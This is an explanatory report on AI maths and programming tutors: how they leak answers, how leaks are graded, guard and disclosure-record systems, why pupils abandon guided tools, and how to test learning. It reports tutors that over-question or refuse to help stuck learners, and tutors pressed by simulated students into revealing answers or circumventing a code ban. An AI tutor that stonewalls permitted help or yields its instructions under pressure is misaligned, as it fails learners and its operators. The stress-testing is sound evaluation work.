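Some AI tutors keep asking questions after the learner has understood. When human tutors at Eedi changed LearnLM's drafts, 44.3% of their changes were to the pace of the conversation. Those changes affected about one in nine of all drafts. The tutors described pupils who had the right answer, knew why and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept asking them to dig deeper. To find such conversations, a builder can look for questions that continue after the learner has given a correct answer and a reason, or for a run of replies like "ok" or "don't know" with no new work. One request for an explanation is usually enough, and after that the tutor should set another problem or stop.

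A hint can give away the answer without stating it. If the tutor asks Farah "What is 41 × 2?", a search for the number 82 wouldn't flag the hint, but she no longer has to choose the speed or decide to multiply. A designer can catch such hints by showing them to someone who hasn't seen the problem. If that person can reply correctly, the hint has already made the decisions the learner should make. They could answer "What is 41 × 2?" at once, but wouldn't know how to respond to "Look again at the speed you used."

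Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accidentally give an example of this in a conversation they present as good tutoring. In the problem, a student means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number is 81, so the correct answer is 81² = 6,561. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks the simulated student to calculate it. It then wrongly says that 81 is the correct answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for it.

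The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates him on working it out by himself, which also praises wrong work. The tutor's instructions contained the problem but no solution, and the untrained model can solve only about two thirds of such problems. The judges might not have noticed the error either, because their instructions covered leaks and style, not whether the maths was right.

If the notes include a solution, a builder can use it to check whether each "exactly" or "well done" follows correct work. Software can flag praise that follows a number missing from the solution, but a person should review these cases because the learner may have used another valid method. Praise for partly correct work also needs care. Farah was right to multiply by two hours, but if the tutor writes only "Great work!" after her 190, she will reasonably think 190 is correct.

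The fourth failure, a wrong diagnosis, is harder to spot because the hint can still be a good one. Farah might have got 95 by reading "then at 41 km/h" as "then 41 km/h faster". In that case she already knows how to find a distance, since 95 × 2 follows the rule. The teaching hint won't help her because she needs to reread the question.

Models are often weak at judging what a student knows. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* cites tests in which leading models did poorly. In the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved how the tutor guided students, but the tutor's score for locating their mistakes fell slightly, from 0.39 to about 0.35.

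During a conversation, the clearest warning sign is a learner who repeats the same mistake after a hint or says "that's not what I did". The tutor should then ask how she got the number instead of making the same hint more specific. Before launch, a builder can give the tutor the same problem with two different mistakes, such as Dan's 1,662.5 and a pupil's 3,325. If the hints are the same, the tutor isn't using its diagnosis, even if it has a component for producing one. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) warns that adding a component to a tutoring system doesn't prove that it affects what the tutor does next.

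## Testing whether the tutor gives the answer away

Instructions and training don't guarantee that a tutor will withhold the answer, so a builder has to collect many of its replies and count the leaks. Two people counting leaks in the same conversations will get different totals unless they agree on what a leak is. One may count only the fare of 1,708 cents, while the other also counts 82 km, the distance for the last two hours.

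### What counts as a leak

Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, offer a rubric that largely solves this problem. They wrote it to study whether tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally, but it works for any tutor. A reply leaks if it states any part of the final answer, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to work out. Equivalent forms count too, so "20 + 4" gives away 24. The grader asks three questions in order:

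1. Has the student already stated this content? If so, it isn't a leak.
2. Does the reply reveal a result, a concept or a link in the reasoning that the student should reach alone? If so, it is a leak.
3. Does the reply only ask a question, point in a direction or narrow the search? If so, it isn't a leak.

Suppose Farah has correctly worked out that the bus first travels 162 km but thinks it then travels another 190 km. The table applies the rubric to four possible replies.

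| Reply to Farah | Leak? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fare is 1,708 cents. | Yes | It states the final answer. |
| The bus goes 82 km in the last two hours. What will you do with the two distances? | Yes | It states a key intermediate result. |
| Work out (54 × 3 + 41 × 2) × 7. | Yes | It makes every decision for her and leaves only arithmetic. |
| Your 162 km is right. Look again at the speed you used for the last two hours. | No | It repeats her own result and narrows the search without giving the right speed. |

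The rubric has a separate label for whether a reply leaves the student any real work. Telling Farah the fare leaves her none. She still has some if the tutor leaks only that the second distance is 82 km, because she has to decide how to use it. Recording both labels lets a builder distinguish a partial leak from one that leaves the student nothing to do.

Three researchers independently graded 180 tutor replies with the rubric. Their agreement on whether a reply leaked the answer was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A judge model's agreement with them was 0.87. The researchers appear to have refined the rubric on the same conversations, so new graders may agree less often.

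The judge model's instructions were also stricter than the rubric. It had to choose "leak" when in doubt, and to count as a leak any hint so specific that only one next thought is possible. A judge could reasonably flag "Look again at the speed you used" under those instructions, although a person using the three questions would not. A school comparing two tutors should therefore have the same graders use the same wording for both.

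Leak rates also depend on whether graders count replies or conversations. If a tutor gives away the answer in 5% of its replies at random, about 40% of its ten-reply conversations will contain a leak. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions designed to provoke bad teaching. The models that gave away the answer least often still did so in 14% to 16% of single replies, and one model did so in 37.9% of its chemistry replies. A broader measure of harmful teaching rose by 6 to 11 percentage points on average in longer conversations.

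### Leak rates when students press for the answer

Jin Zhao and colleagues tested tutors on 240 school maths problems. Each tutor had the correct answer and instructions never to reveal it. The student was a small model that the researchers had trained to keep pressing for the answer instead of working on the problem. They counted a leak only if the tutor revealed the final answer. Software searched each reply for the number, and a judge model then decided whether the tutor had given the answer away.

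The researchers also tried two defences. One made the tutor reason about how to guide the student before writing its reply. The other used a second model to check each draft and a third to rewrite any that gave the answer away.

| Tutor | Leaks with no defence | Leaks when it reasons first | Leaks when a second model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
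| Qwen 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| MathDial-SFT | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| SocraticLM | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | not tested | not tested |

The last three tutors in the table were specially trained to teach, but they still gave answers away under pressure. TutorRL-7B, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained from Qwen 7B with reinforcement learning, did so as often as the original model, though it took a little longer, an average of 8.7 turns instead of 6.3.

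GPT-5 did far better than the other tutors, even without a defence, but the narrow definition of a leak made it look somewhat better than it was. In one conversation, it told the student that the answer lay in a small range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak, but a grader using the *EduFair-Bench* rubric might well have.

Both defences worked well for every model except Qwen 7B, the smallest. The model has to be capable enough to plan a useful hint, or to rewrite a bad one without repeating the answer. The checking defence appears to use the same judge that scored the conversations. If so, any leak the judge missed while checking would also be missing from the results.

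The defences also helped outside maths. Qwen 7B leaked the answer in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy, and just as often in those about programming tasks. When it reasoned before replying, the rate fell to 10% for the multiple-choice questions and 41% for programming. Programming is harder to protect because a tutor can give a little code at each step until the pieces form a complete program.

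The result also depends heavily on the simulated student. Before training their own simulated student, Zhao and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to extract the answer. Qwen 32B leaked the answer to that student in only 4% of conversations, largely because the student solved 75% of the problems itself. A company could therefore truthfully report a 4% leak rate for a tutor that leaks the answer in 70% of conversations with a student that tries harder to get it.

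The weaker student's results give a rough check on whether the defences make a tutor less useful. It solved 73% of the problems when Qwen 32B reasoned first and 76% when a second model checked the drafts, so neither defence seems to have hindered it. However, it may have been able to solve most of the problems without good hints.

### Checking a reply before the learner sees it

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to check drafts. One part of the system sets how much the tutor may reveal, a language model writes the reply, and a separate guard controls whether it is sent. The system has five levels of help, illustrated here with the bus problem.

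| Level | What the tutor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask for the learner's next step | What would you work out first? |
| 1 | Suggest a smaller goal or a distinction | Treat the two parts of the journey separately. |
| 2 | State a concept without applying it | Distance is speed multiplied by time. |
| 3 | Name the procedure but leave the calculation | Multiply the speed in the last two hours by the time. |
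| 4 | Give the worked answer | The full solution, ending in 1,708 cents |

In this system, the current level determines whether a reply is a leak. The full solution is a leak at level 1 but not after the teacher has released it. A student can't unlock level 4 by claiming to have permission, because the system checks for a record from an instructor, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. In a small test, it rejected all 20 false claims and accepted all 20 genuine releases.

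The guard first applies fixed rules, such as searching for the answer, numbers that lead to it, and equations. Its more cautious setting also has a model check the whole conversation alongside the correct solution. If either check fails, the learner gets a standard reply for that level.

Kadir tried a strict version of the guard on 599 replies written by Gemini 3.5. A majority of three judge models flagged 181 of the original replies as leaks and none of the guarded ones. But the guard had replaced 581 of the 599 replies with standard text, and helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

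A later test of the cautious setting followed a method fixed in advance and used 40 new problems and 480 conversations in which students tried to get the answer. The guard cut flagged conversations from 42 to 8. It replaced 336 of 800 replies, and helpfulness fell by 0.19 on the same scale.

These counts probably miss most of the leaks. Three people rated a sample from this test, and the judge models had flagged only about 10% of the items that at least two of them considered leaks. By the human ratings, the leak rate fell from 27% to 13%, so the guard seems to have removed about half of the leaks, not the four fifths implied by the judge models' counts. The human ratings are uncertain too, because the raters often disagreed.

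Fixed rules can also look much better than they are. Kadir revised an early version of the rules until they sorted 200 examples perfectly. The same rules caught none of the leaks in 200 new examples, where the leaks were disguised. A builder should set some test conversations aside and never use them to improve the tutor.

### A record of what each learner has seen

A check that covers only one conversation can miss a leak that builds up over several. Suppose a learner is working on a problem about a bus, one of the examples in *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026). If the tutor gives the learner the figure 162 km on Monday and 82 km on Tuesday, neither conversation contains much of the solution. Muttineni, Narayan and David therefore keep a permanent record of what the tutor has disclosed to each learner about each problem.

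Their system first breaks the solution into linked steps. The bus problem has four steps. Two multiplications give 162 and 82, adding those results gives 244, and a third multiplication gives 1,708.

Before sending a reply, the system works out which steps the learner could complete after reading it. This set, C, starts with every result the tutor has disclosed. The system adds any step that uses a type of calculation the tutor has demonstrated, as long as the earlier results the step needs are already in C. It repeats this until it can't add any more.

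The system sends the reply only if C does not contain the final answer and the steps in C do not exceed a set share of the solution, called the budget. When calculating this share, the system leaves out steps the learner has already done correctly, both from C and from the solution, so that a learner who is making progress can keep getting help.

Suppose a learner has not yet solved any steps and the budget is 0.5. The tutor's reply would disclose 162 and demonstrate only multiplication. The learner could then find 82 by multiplying 41 by 2, both given in the question. She couldn't find 244, which needs addition, and without 244 she couldn't find the fare. C would contain two of the four steps, exactly the budget of half, so the system would send the reply.

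If the tutor also demonstrated addition, she could find 244 and then multiply it by 7 to get 1,708. The final answer would be in C, so the system would withhold the reply and send a guiding question instead.

This is a crude model of what a pupil knows. Most pupils who get this problem can already add, but they may not know that they should add the distances. The rule also treats speed times time as the same skill as distance times price, so it assumes that a pupil who has seen one can do the other.

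The system also allows some replies that count as leaks under the rubric. Farah found 162 by herself, which leaves three steps. If the tutor told her that the second distance is 82, it would give away only one of them, so the system would send the reply.

However, the system would also block the worked train example that helped Carla, the beginner. The train problem has the same structure as the bus problem, so its solution shows the multiplication and addition needed to find the bus fare. Such an example also counts as a leak under the judge instructions in *EduFair-Bench*, whereas Kadir lets the platform permit it. A teacher should be able to allow such examples for pupils who are new to a topic, even though some will just copy the method.

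Muttineni and colleagues tested the record with two small models as tutors, on 60 problems. When the tutors solved the same problem with different numbers for a scripted learner, the learner could work out the original answer in 58% of attempts with one tutor and 100% with the other. Checking single replies or single conversations did not reduce these rates, but the record cut them to 8% and 18%. Most of the remaining leaks occurred because the system failed to recognise that two problems had the same structure. When learners collected results piece by piece, the record did no better than checking each conversation separately, and both methods left leaks in 6% or 7% of attempts.

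### Measuring honest completion as well

A tutor can avoid leaking answers by refusing to help at all, so Muttineni and colleagues report honest completion beside every leak rate. Honest completion is the share of problems that a genuine learner still finishes with the safeguard in place. In the test with real models, scripted honest learners finished 98% of problems with the record and 99% or 100% without any safeguard.

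The researchers also simulated 3,000 problems to see the drawbacks of a tighter budget. The table shows how often learners collected the answer in pieces and how often a weak but honest learner finished a problem.

| Budget | Leak rate | Honest completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.6% | 85.9% |
| 0.40 | 19.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 24.6% | 94.0% |
| 0.60 | 27.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 33.0% | 95.2% |

Lowering the budget from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces leaks by 8.4 percentage points and completion by only 1.2. Lowering it again to 0.25 reduces leaks by another 11 points but also reduces completion by 8.1. Whether the second reduction is worthwhile depends on how many learners are trying to extract answers. If they account for 100 of every 1,000 problems and everyone else resembles the weak honest learner, it would prevent 11 leaks but leave honest learners with 73 more unfinished problems.

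A buyer who checks only how well tutors withhold solutions could easily choose a bad one. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models linear algebra questions from simulated students. The models were supposed to withhold the solution from students who lacked the necessary knowledge and give it to those who had mastered it. When students didn't press for the answer, Qwen3-80B withheld the solution from 99.3% of the students who weren't ready for it, but gave it to only 1.1% of those who were. GPT-5 withheld it from 91.2% of the students who weren't ready and gave it to all of those who were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 98% on both measures, which shows that a tutor can do well on both. But it usually gave the solution away when students pressed for it.

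A builder can set a pass mark for each kind of error. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) treats blocking legitimate questions as the critical constraint on a tutor's safeguards. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) uses two pass marks for a programming tutor. The safeguards may revise at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and at least 95% of replies to students who press for answers must stay within the permitted level of help.

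The tutor failed both tests at first. The safeguards revised 43% of replies to honest requests, and only about 77% of replies under pressure stayed within the limit. Pisan then made the judge model record a reason for each objection, which revealed problems that the scores didn't show. For example, the tutor followed a ban on giving code but told the student in words exactly what the bug was. After several rounds of changes, the safeguards revised 0% of replies to honest requests, and 100% of replies under pressure stayed within the limit.

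That final result is limited evidence, because each run had only about two dozen scripted messages and Pisan had repeatedly adjusted the tutor after seeing how it handled them. Even if all 24 messages had pressed for answers, a tutor that exceeded its limit one time in ten would still have an 8% chance of staying within it every time.

Scripted students are the main weakness of nearly all these tests. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that it is hard to know whether a system developed with simulated students is reliable unless someone has checked the simulation. The honest learner in Muttineni and colleagues' tests asks for hints and requests a result only after two have failed, but a real pupil might stop after one. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) found that in 1,260 sessions with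 a chemistry tutor, each further turn on which a student was stuck lowered the odds of recovering on the next one by 12.7%. A test should therefore include learners who are still stuck after several hints.

A school can run a small version of these tests before it buys a tutor. Staff could hold 100 conversations in which they press for the answer and 100 in which they play honest pupils, including some who stay stuck. Two teachers could then grade the replies separately, using the three questions, and count how many of the honest pupils finish. If the tutor gives the answer away in 5 of the 100 conversations under pressure, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 2% to 11%, so the school would have no good reason to prefer it to a tutor that did so in 8.

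## Keeping learners from giving up or switching tools

Even if an AI tutor passes every test for leaking answers, pupils can still get them by pasting the problem into another chatbot. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a lecturer who built a guarded chatbot for a course of about fifteen students. It was excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unguarded model was "two browser tabs away".

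The value of a guarded tutor therefore depends on how many learners stay with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict tutor adds 4 marks to the later test score of each pupil who keeps using it, while each pupil who switches to a tool that gives answers loses 5. If 30 of 100 pupils switch, the class gains an average of 1.3 marks. A more generous tutor might add only 3 marks for each pupil who stays, but if only 10 leave, the class gains more, an average of 2.2 marks.

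### How often learners leave, unlock or ignore a tutor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish how many learners turn on their guided modes or how soon they turn them off. Most usage figures come from single courses and from Khan Academy, the nonprofit that makes the AI tutor Khanmigo. Learners may see little reason to use a guided mode if it takes more effort and still does the work for them. A college writing teacher who tried ChatGPT's study mode for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) found that it refused to write an essay, then rewrote the opening paragraph as an "example".

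In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), 20 of 132 students (15%) on an introductory Python course said they had used a chatbot other than their assigned tutor during three short tasks. The researchers had randomly given each student one of four AI tutors. Two replied only with questions, and two gave brief explanations but no complete code. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

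Students whose tutor asked questions and could see their work were more likely to use another chatbot (23%) than students in the other groups (9% to 15%). With only about 30 students per group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The true overall rate is probably higher, because students reported their own use and the researchers excluded anyone who never used the tutor, some of whom may have gone straight to ChatGPT.

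Most of the students who went elsewhere complained that the guidance was inadequate, and four said the conversation went in circles. Students on the cybersecurity course in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* had similar complaints, for example that the advice about fixing code was generic. Thirteen switched to other resources, often the course's Discord chat group or another AI model. Another eleven had a good reason to stop, as they said they had outgrown the tutor.

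A designer can also let students see the answer without leaving the tool. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that withheld code unless students pressed a "See Solution" button. Of the 885 students who used the tutor for a programming lab, half never pressed the button and 14% pressed it for all three problems. Students who pressed it every time averaged 66 in their supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. Weaker students had more need of the button, so this gap doesn't show that it harmed anyone.

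Students said they pressed the button because they were stuck, short of time, curious or lazy. Time pressure may matter less than they thought, because those who started on the last day were no more likely to press it than most others. The tutor didn't have access to the problem description, which may have made its hints worse and the button more tempting. Everyone had the button, so the study can't show how many students the button kept from opening ChatGPT.

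Many learners keep practising without unlocking the answer or asking the tutor for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy's website during daily remedial sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and set to coach them without giving answers. In the second year, the researchers could match the messages of 563 pupils to their exercises. Although 96% of these pupils wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

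| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

The bare answers may show that pupils were making little effort, but pupils will also answer briefly when a tutor keeps asking short questions.

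Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports much lower use, with only around 15% of students with access engaging with Khanmigo. It doesn't define "engaging", and the Tennessee pupils had time set aside for practice. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, many students who had to open a separate chat would keep guessing, stall or stop practising.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat open automatically. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students used it, so having to click to open the chat was probably not the main obstacle. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can already use the technology as a good tutor, but most students don't. Khan Academy has since made Khanmigo part of the exercises, where it asks students to explain their answers. The trial ended before schools received this version. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed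 How I Think About AI*, Khan notes that students can still choose not to engage.

University students also tend to use AI tutors unevenly. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 60.8% of 11,406 students tried their course's AI tutor. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, although those who stayed used it more. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), students used four restricted course chatbots mostly at the end of the semester, when they had little time left for hints. They used a fifth chatbot much more steadily because it was part of their weekly coursework. The courses differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests teachers can increase use by planning work around a tutor.

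### Liking a tutor and learning from it

Learners' ratings of a tutor can help predict whether they will keep using it, but ratings are a poor measure of learning because useful practice can feel slower and less comfortable than being given the answer.

Students' complaints aren't necessarily a sign of good teaching, though. Eastwood and colleagues found that students rated the tutor that saw their work and asked them questions 3.53 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the other tutors. Afterwards, 48% of the lower-rated tutor's students could fully explain a bug they had fixed, compared with 67% of those whose tutor saw their work and explained things directly. That difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the frustration was worthwhile.

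In Blasco and Charisi's experiment, a chatbot that asked questions raised students' engagement, but they found it less helpful. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study in which students rated Socratic hints as less helpful, less accurate and more time-consuming than other feedback. Experts viewed the hints more favourably, but neither group's opinion shows which feedback taught more.

Students' praise for AI tools needs the same caution. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI tools on CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course, made students feel they had a personal tutor. That feeling is a good reason to expect students to come back, but it isn't evidence that they learned more. Walker and colleagues describe studies in which students found AI feedback more useful and motivating than teachers' feedback but learned about as much from either.

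Students may tolerate some interruption if it leads to help they want. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested *HelpCoach*, a chatbot add-on that checks each question before sending it. If a student writes only "What am I doing wrong", HelpCoach asks which topic they need help with and what kind of help they want, such as a hint, an explanation or the answer. After both groups were trained in how to ask for help, twenty students learned web programming with HelpCoach and twenty used a similar chatbot without it.

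Students generally didn't find HelpCoach distracting, giving it a median distraction rating of 3 out of 7, and they skipped its prompt for only 8% of their questions. A week later, their scores on a six-question test had risen by 1.9 points since the start, compared with 0.3 for the other group. Only 30 of the 40 students came back, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Students were most annoyed when they had to choose from options that didn't fit their question, especially when they only wanted a quick fact about syntax. An earlier version showed prompts on every second message, and students who already asked good questions found them disruptive. HelpCoach never refused to help, so its good ratings are weak evidence of how students would react to a tutor that does.

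### How students clicked through hints in older software

Students were getting around guided help long before they had chatbots, by clicking through hints until the last one gave the answer. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported in 2000 that students using a geometry tutoring program often waited a long time before asking for help, then focused on the most specific hints and ignored the earlier ones.

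In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues used the term "gaming the system" for students rushing through hints, or trying one answer after another, until a maths program let them continue. Students who frequently did this scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers accounted for earlier achievement. This was a correlation, and students who dislike maths may both game the software and learn less for other reasons.

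Some designers made students wait a few seconds before the next hint. This prevents rapid clicking but also holds up students who have read the first hint and still don't understand. Others tried to teach better habits. Jin and colleagues describe the Help Tutor, which used rules to detect when students were misusing hints and told them how to use help properly. It improved how students asked for help, but trials did not find that they learned more geometry.

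Baker and colleagues tried another remedy in 2006. When a student gamed the system, an animated character showed displeasure and set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Students gamed the system less. Those who got many extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did, although the researchers had not chosen these students at random. The exercises made up for some of the practice students had avoided, which neither a delay nor advice does by itself.

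These remedies worked in programs that students often used in class, where the program's last hint was usually the quickest way to get an answer. A student at home today can respond to a delay or a scolding message by opening another chatbot.

### Ways to reduce frustration

Simply banning a tutor from giving answers can cause a lot of frustration. Ahtisham and colleagues had a model write a reply to each of 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. When they told it only to guide the student and not give the answer, it asked another question every time. A tutor also needs instructions for what to do when its questions don't help.

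| What the tutor can do | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| State the reason for holding back | No direct test |
| Accept a partial attempt | Indirect, from course logs and Khan Academy's product tests |
| Limit the number of questions | The best of the six, but from logs, not a trial |
| Show progress | No direct test |
| Release the solution after real effort | Some evidence for explained answers after an attempt, but none that it stops learners leaving |
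| Follow the solution with a similar problem | Some evidence that it helps learning, but none that it reduces frustration |

The support for limiting questions comes from the chemistry tutor's logs. One in five sessions ended before the student had sent ten messages or reached the calculation. In those sessions, students went back to questions about basic concepts after 60% of their messages about planning a solution, compared with 18% in sessions that reached the calculation.

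After one of the tutor's prepared questions failed, students gave a correct answer next in 28.1% of cases when the tutor asked another question and in 39.8% when it addressed their mistake instead. The second figure comes from only 88 cases, and those students may have been easier to help because the tutor could identify their mistake. Still, a sensible rule is to ask one question and, if it fails, respond to what the student has done.

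That is only possible if the tutor accepts partial work. Khan Academy limited Khanmigo's maths checker to the steps the student had already done, instead of letting it work out the remaining ones too. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often and replied 0.4 seconds faster. The test didn't measure frustration, but students who get a reply about their own work have less reason to feel ignored.

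An assistant can explain in one sentence why students should do the work themselves. The lecturer in *A Tool-Invariant Framework* tells students that homework is the gym, not the job, and that an AI that does it for them is like a forklift at the gym. This may persuade a student who has forgotten why the exercise matters, but one who already agrees and has a deadline in ten minutes will probably want more practical help.

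A progress display is also simple to add, and it should help learners who can't tell whether they are near the end. But the tutor has to count the steps correctly, which is difficult when a problem has several valid methods.

Giving the solution matters most when the tutor has no useful hints left. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a human tutor who checked the AI's messages said that pupils quite often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question, so the tutor overrode the AI. A chatbot working alone needs a rule for when to give the solution. It could do so after two different attempts that show some working, and explain this to the learner at the start. Cao and colleagues found that explained answers can teach more than encouragement alone, which makes such a rule easier to defend.

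A similar problem afterwards may annoy someone who thought they had finished, so one short problem is better than a new worksheet.

### A frustrating exchange, rewritten

Gabriel has worked out that a bus travels 162 km in the first three hours, and he tells the AI tutor he doesn't know what to do next. The tutor praises his start and asks what information the question gives, so he copies out the second speed and time. It then asks what he knows about speed and how speed relates to distance, although he has just used that relation to get 162 km. When he writes "just tell me", the tutor says it can't give answers and asks again what he knows about speed. Gabriel opens another chatbot and gets the answer within seconds.

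A better first reply would be: "Your 162 km is right, and that's about a quarter of the work. Try the same method for the last two hours." If Gabriel still asks for the answer, the tutor could write: "You'll have to do this without me in the test, so please try one more step. If you're still stuck, I'll show you the whole solution."

Gabriel multiplies 41 by 2 to get 82, then multiplies 82 by 7 and answers 574 cents. Because he has made a real attempt, the tutor explains the solution, as it promised, using his own method. It tells him that 574 cents is the correct fare for the last two hours, that the first three hours cost 162 × 7 = 1,134 cents, and that the whole journey therefore costs 1,708 cents.

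The tutor then asks Gabriel to work out the fare for a coach that charges 6 cents per kilometre and travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours, then at 45 km/h for another 2 hours. If he gets 1,260 cents without help, he has probably understood why both parts of the trip count. The second conversation gives him less reason to leave, though no experiment shows that it would have kept him from leaving.

### Learners who lose most when a tutor withholds help

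Each extra question is a greater burden for some learners than for Gabriel. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens educational inequalities, so most advice about these learners is based on judgement.

A hint may depend on something that a pupil who is far behind never learned. Asking how far the bus goes in two hours won't help a pupil who doesn't know what "41 km/h" means. In the chemistry logs, students who asked for help when they had just got stuck gave a correct answer next 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% once they had been stuck for six or more messages. In a test covering 1.36 million conversations, Khan Academy had Khanmigo offer a short review of earlier skills that a student hadn't mastered, and success on the next problem rose slightly, by 2.7%. A pupil who is several years behind will probably need a teacher as well.

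Pupils with disabilities may find the form of the help harder than the maths. A guided chat can turn one problem into ten messages to read and answer, which is hard for a pupil who has dyslexia or types with difficulty. A tutor can make the chat easier to use without giving away any of the reasoning. It can read messages aloud, accept speech and ask for a choice or a number instead of a paragraph. A pupil who has trouble keeping several numbers in mind may also need it to keep the results so far on the screen.

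About a quarter of the pupils in the Khanmigo trial had a special-education designation. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in the program's effect across groups of pupils, but their trial could rule out only large ones, so schools shouldn't assume that one setting suits everyone. If a pupil's support plan allows worked solutions or extra help, a tutor should give them, as Kadir's does, without making the pupil fail twice first.

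A pupil working in a second language may know how to calculate the cost of a journey but not know what "fare" means. The tutor should translate the question or explain the word at once, without counting this as a hint. It should also let the pupil reason in their first language, since a pupil with a correct method may explain it only vaguely in English. In an English lesson, translating could give away the answer, so the teacher has to tell the tutor which skill the pupil is practising.

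## Measuring whether learners learn from the tutor

An AI tutor can withhold answers and keep pupils working for a whole lesson without teaching them more than a worksheet would have. To find out whether pupils learned more, someone has to test them without the tutor and compare their results with those of similar pupils who never used it. This takes months and costs money, so companies and schools may be tempted to rely on figures the software already collects.

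### Why ratings, homework marks and leak rates can't replace a test

Learners can prefer the tool that teaches them less. Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment in England by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) in which 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

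Homework marks have a different problem because learners earn them with the tutor open. In a trial by Chen and colleagues (2025), also in the review, 155 students took an American discrete mathematics course. Those with early access to an AI tutor got better homework marks than the other students, but their unassisted exam results did not differ significantly.

A low leak rate shows that a tutor follows its instructions, but not that its hints are useful.

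Progress within the software can also mislead. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 6,997 American pupils, some of whom had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. Many maths programs treat three correct answers in a row as proof of mastery. Among pupils without AI, the rule raised the share who achieved this in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but a week later those under the rule did no better on a test than those who had been free to move on. Some had probably understood the method and forgotten it, and others may have kept guessing until they got three right by luck.

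### What a fair trial needs

The comparison group should do whatever learners would do without the tutor, which varies by buyer. A school that still uses textbooks needs to know whether the tutor works better than its usual lessons. A school that already pays for maths software needs to know what the AI adds to it. A university whose students all have ChatGPT needs to know whether they learn more with a guided mode than with ordinary ChatGPT. A trial that answers one of these questions may be of little use to the other two buyers.

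Both groups should then take the same test without AI, preferably one written by someone other than the tutor's maker. If pupils have practised the bus problem, a version with new numbers shows whether they remember the method. A journey in three parts, or a problem where pupils are given the fare and must find the speed, shows whether they can adapt it.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial that compared Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at 16, with pupils' usual revision. Medly raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a school program. But many pupils dropped out, the test followed the course instead of an independent standard, and the follow-up was short. Together, these weaknesses make the result provisional, as the paper states.

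A second test some weeks later shows whether the gain lasts. Few trials include one, partly because schools find it hard to give up another lesson and pupils move away or miss the test.

Finally, the results should cover everyone who was offered the tutor, including those who ignored it, which researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. In the two-year Khanmigo trial, pupils left the remedial maths sessions once their scores had improved enough, so counting only those still attending would have excluded many of the tutor's successes. Oreopoulos and Low therefore included everyone who had ever started. They found that the remaining Khanmigo pupils had begun 0.09 standard deviations behind the remaining comparison pupils, so comparing only those two groups would have been unfair.

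### How many learners a trial needs

Counting only the pupils who use a tutor overstates its average benefit to everyone offered it. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of the 40% of pupils who use it by 0.30 SD and does nothing for the other 60%. A school that buys it for all its pupils should expect an average gain of 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 SD, unless it can persuade more of them to use it.

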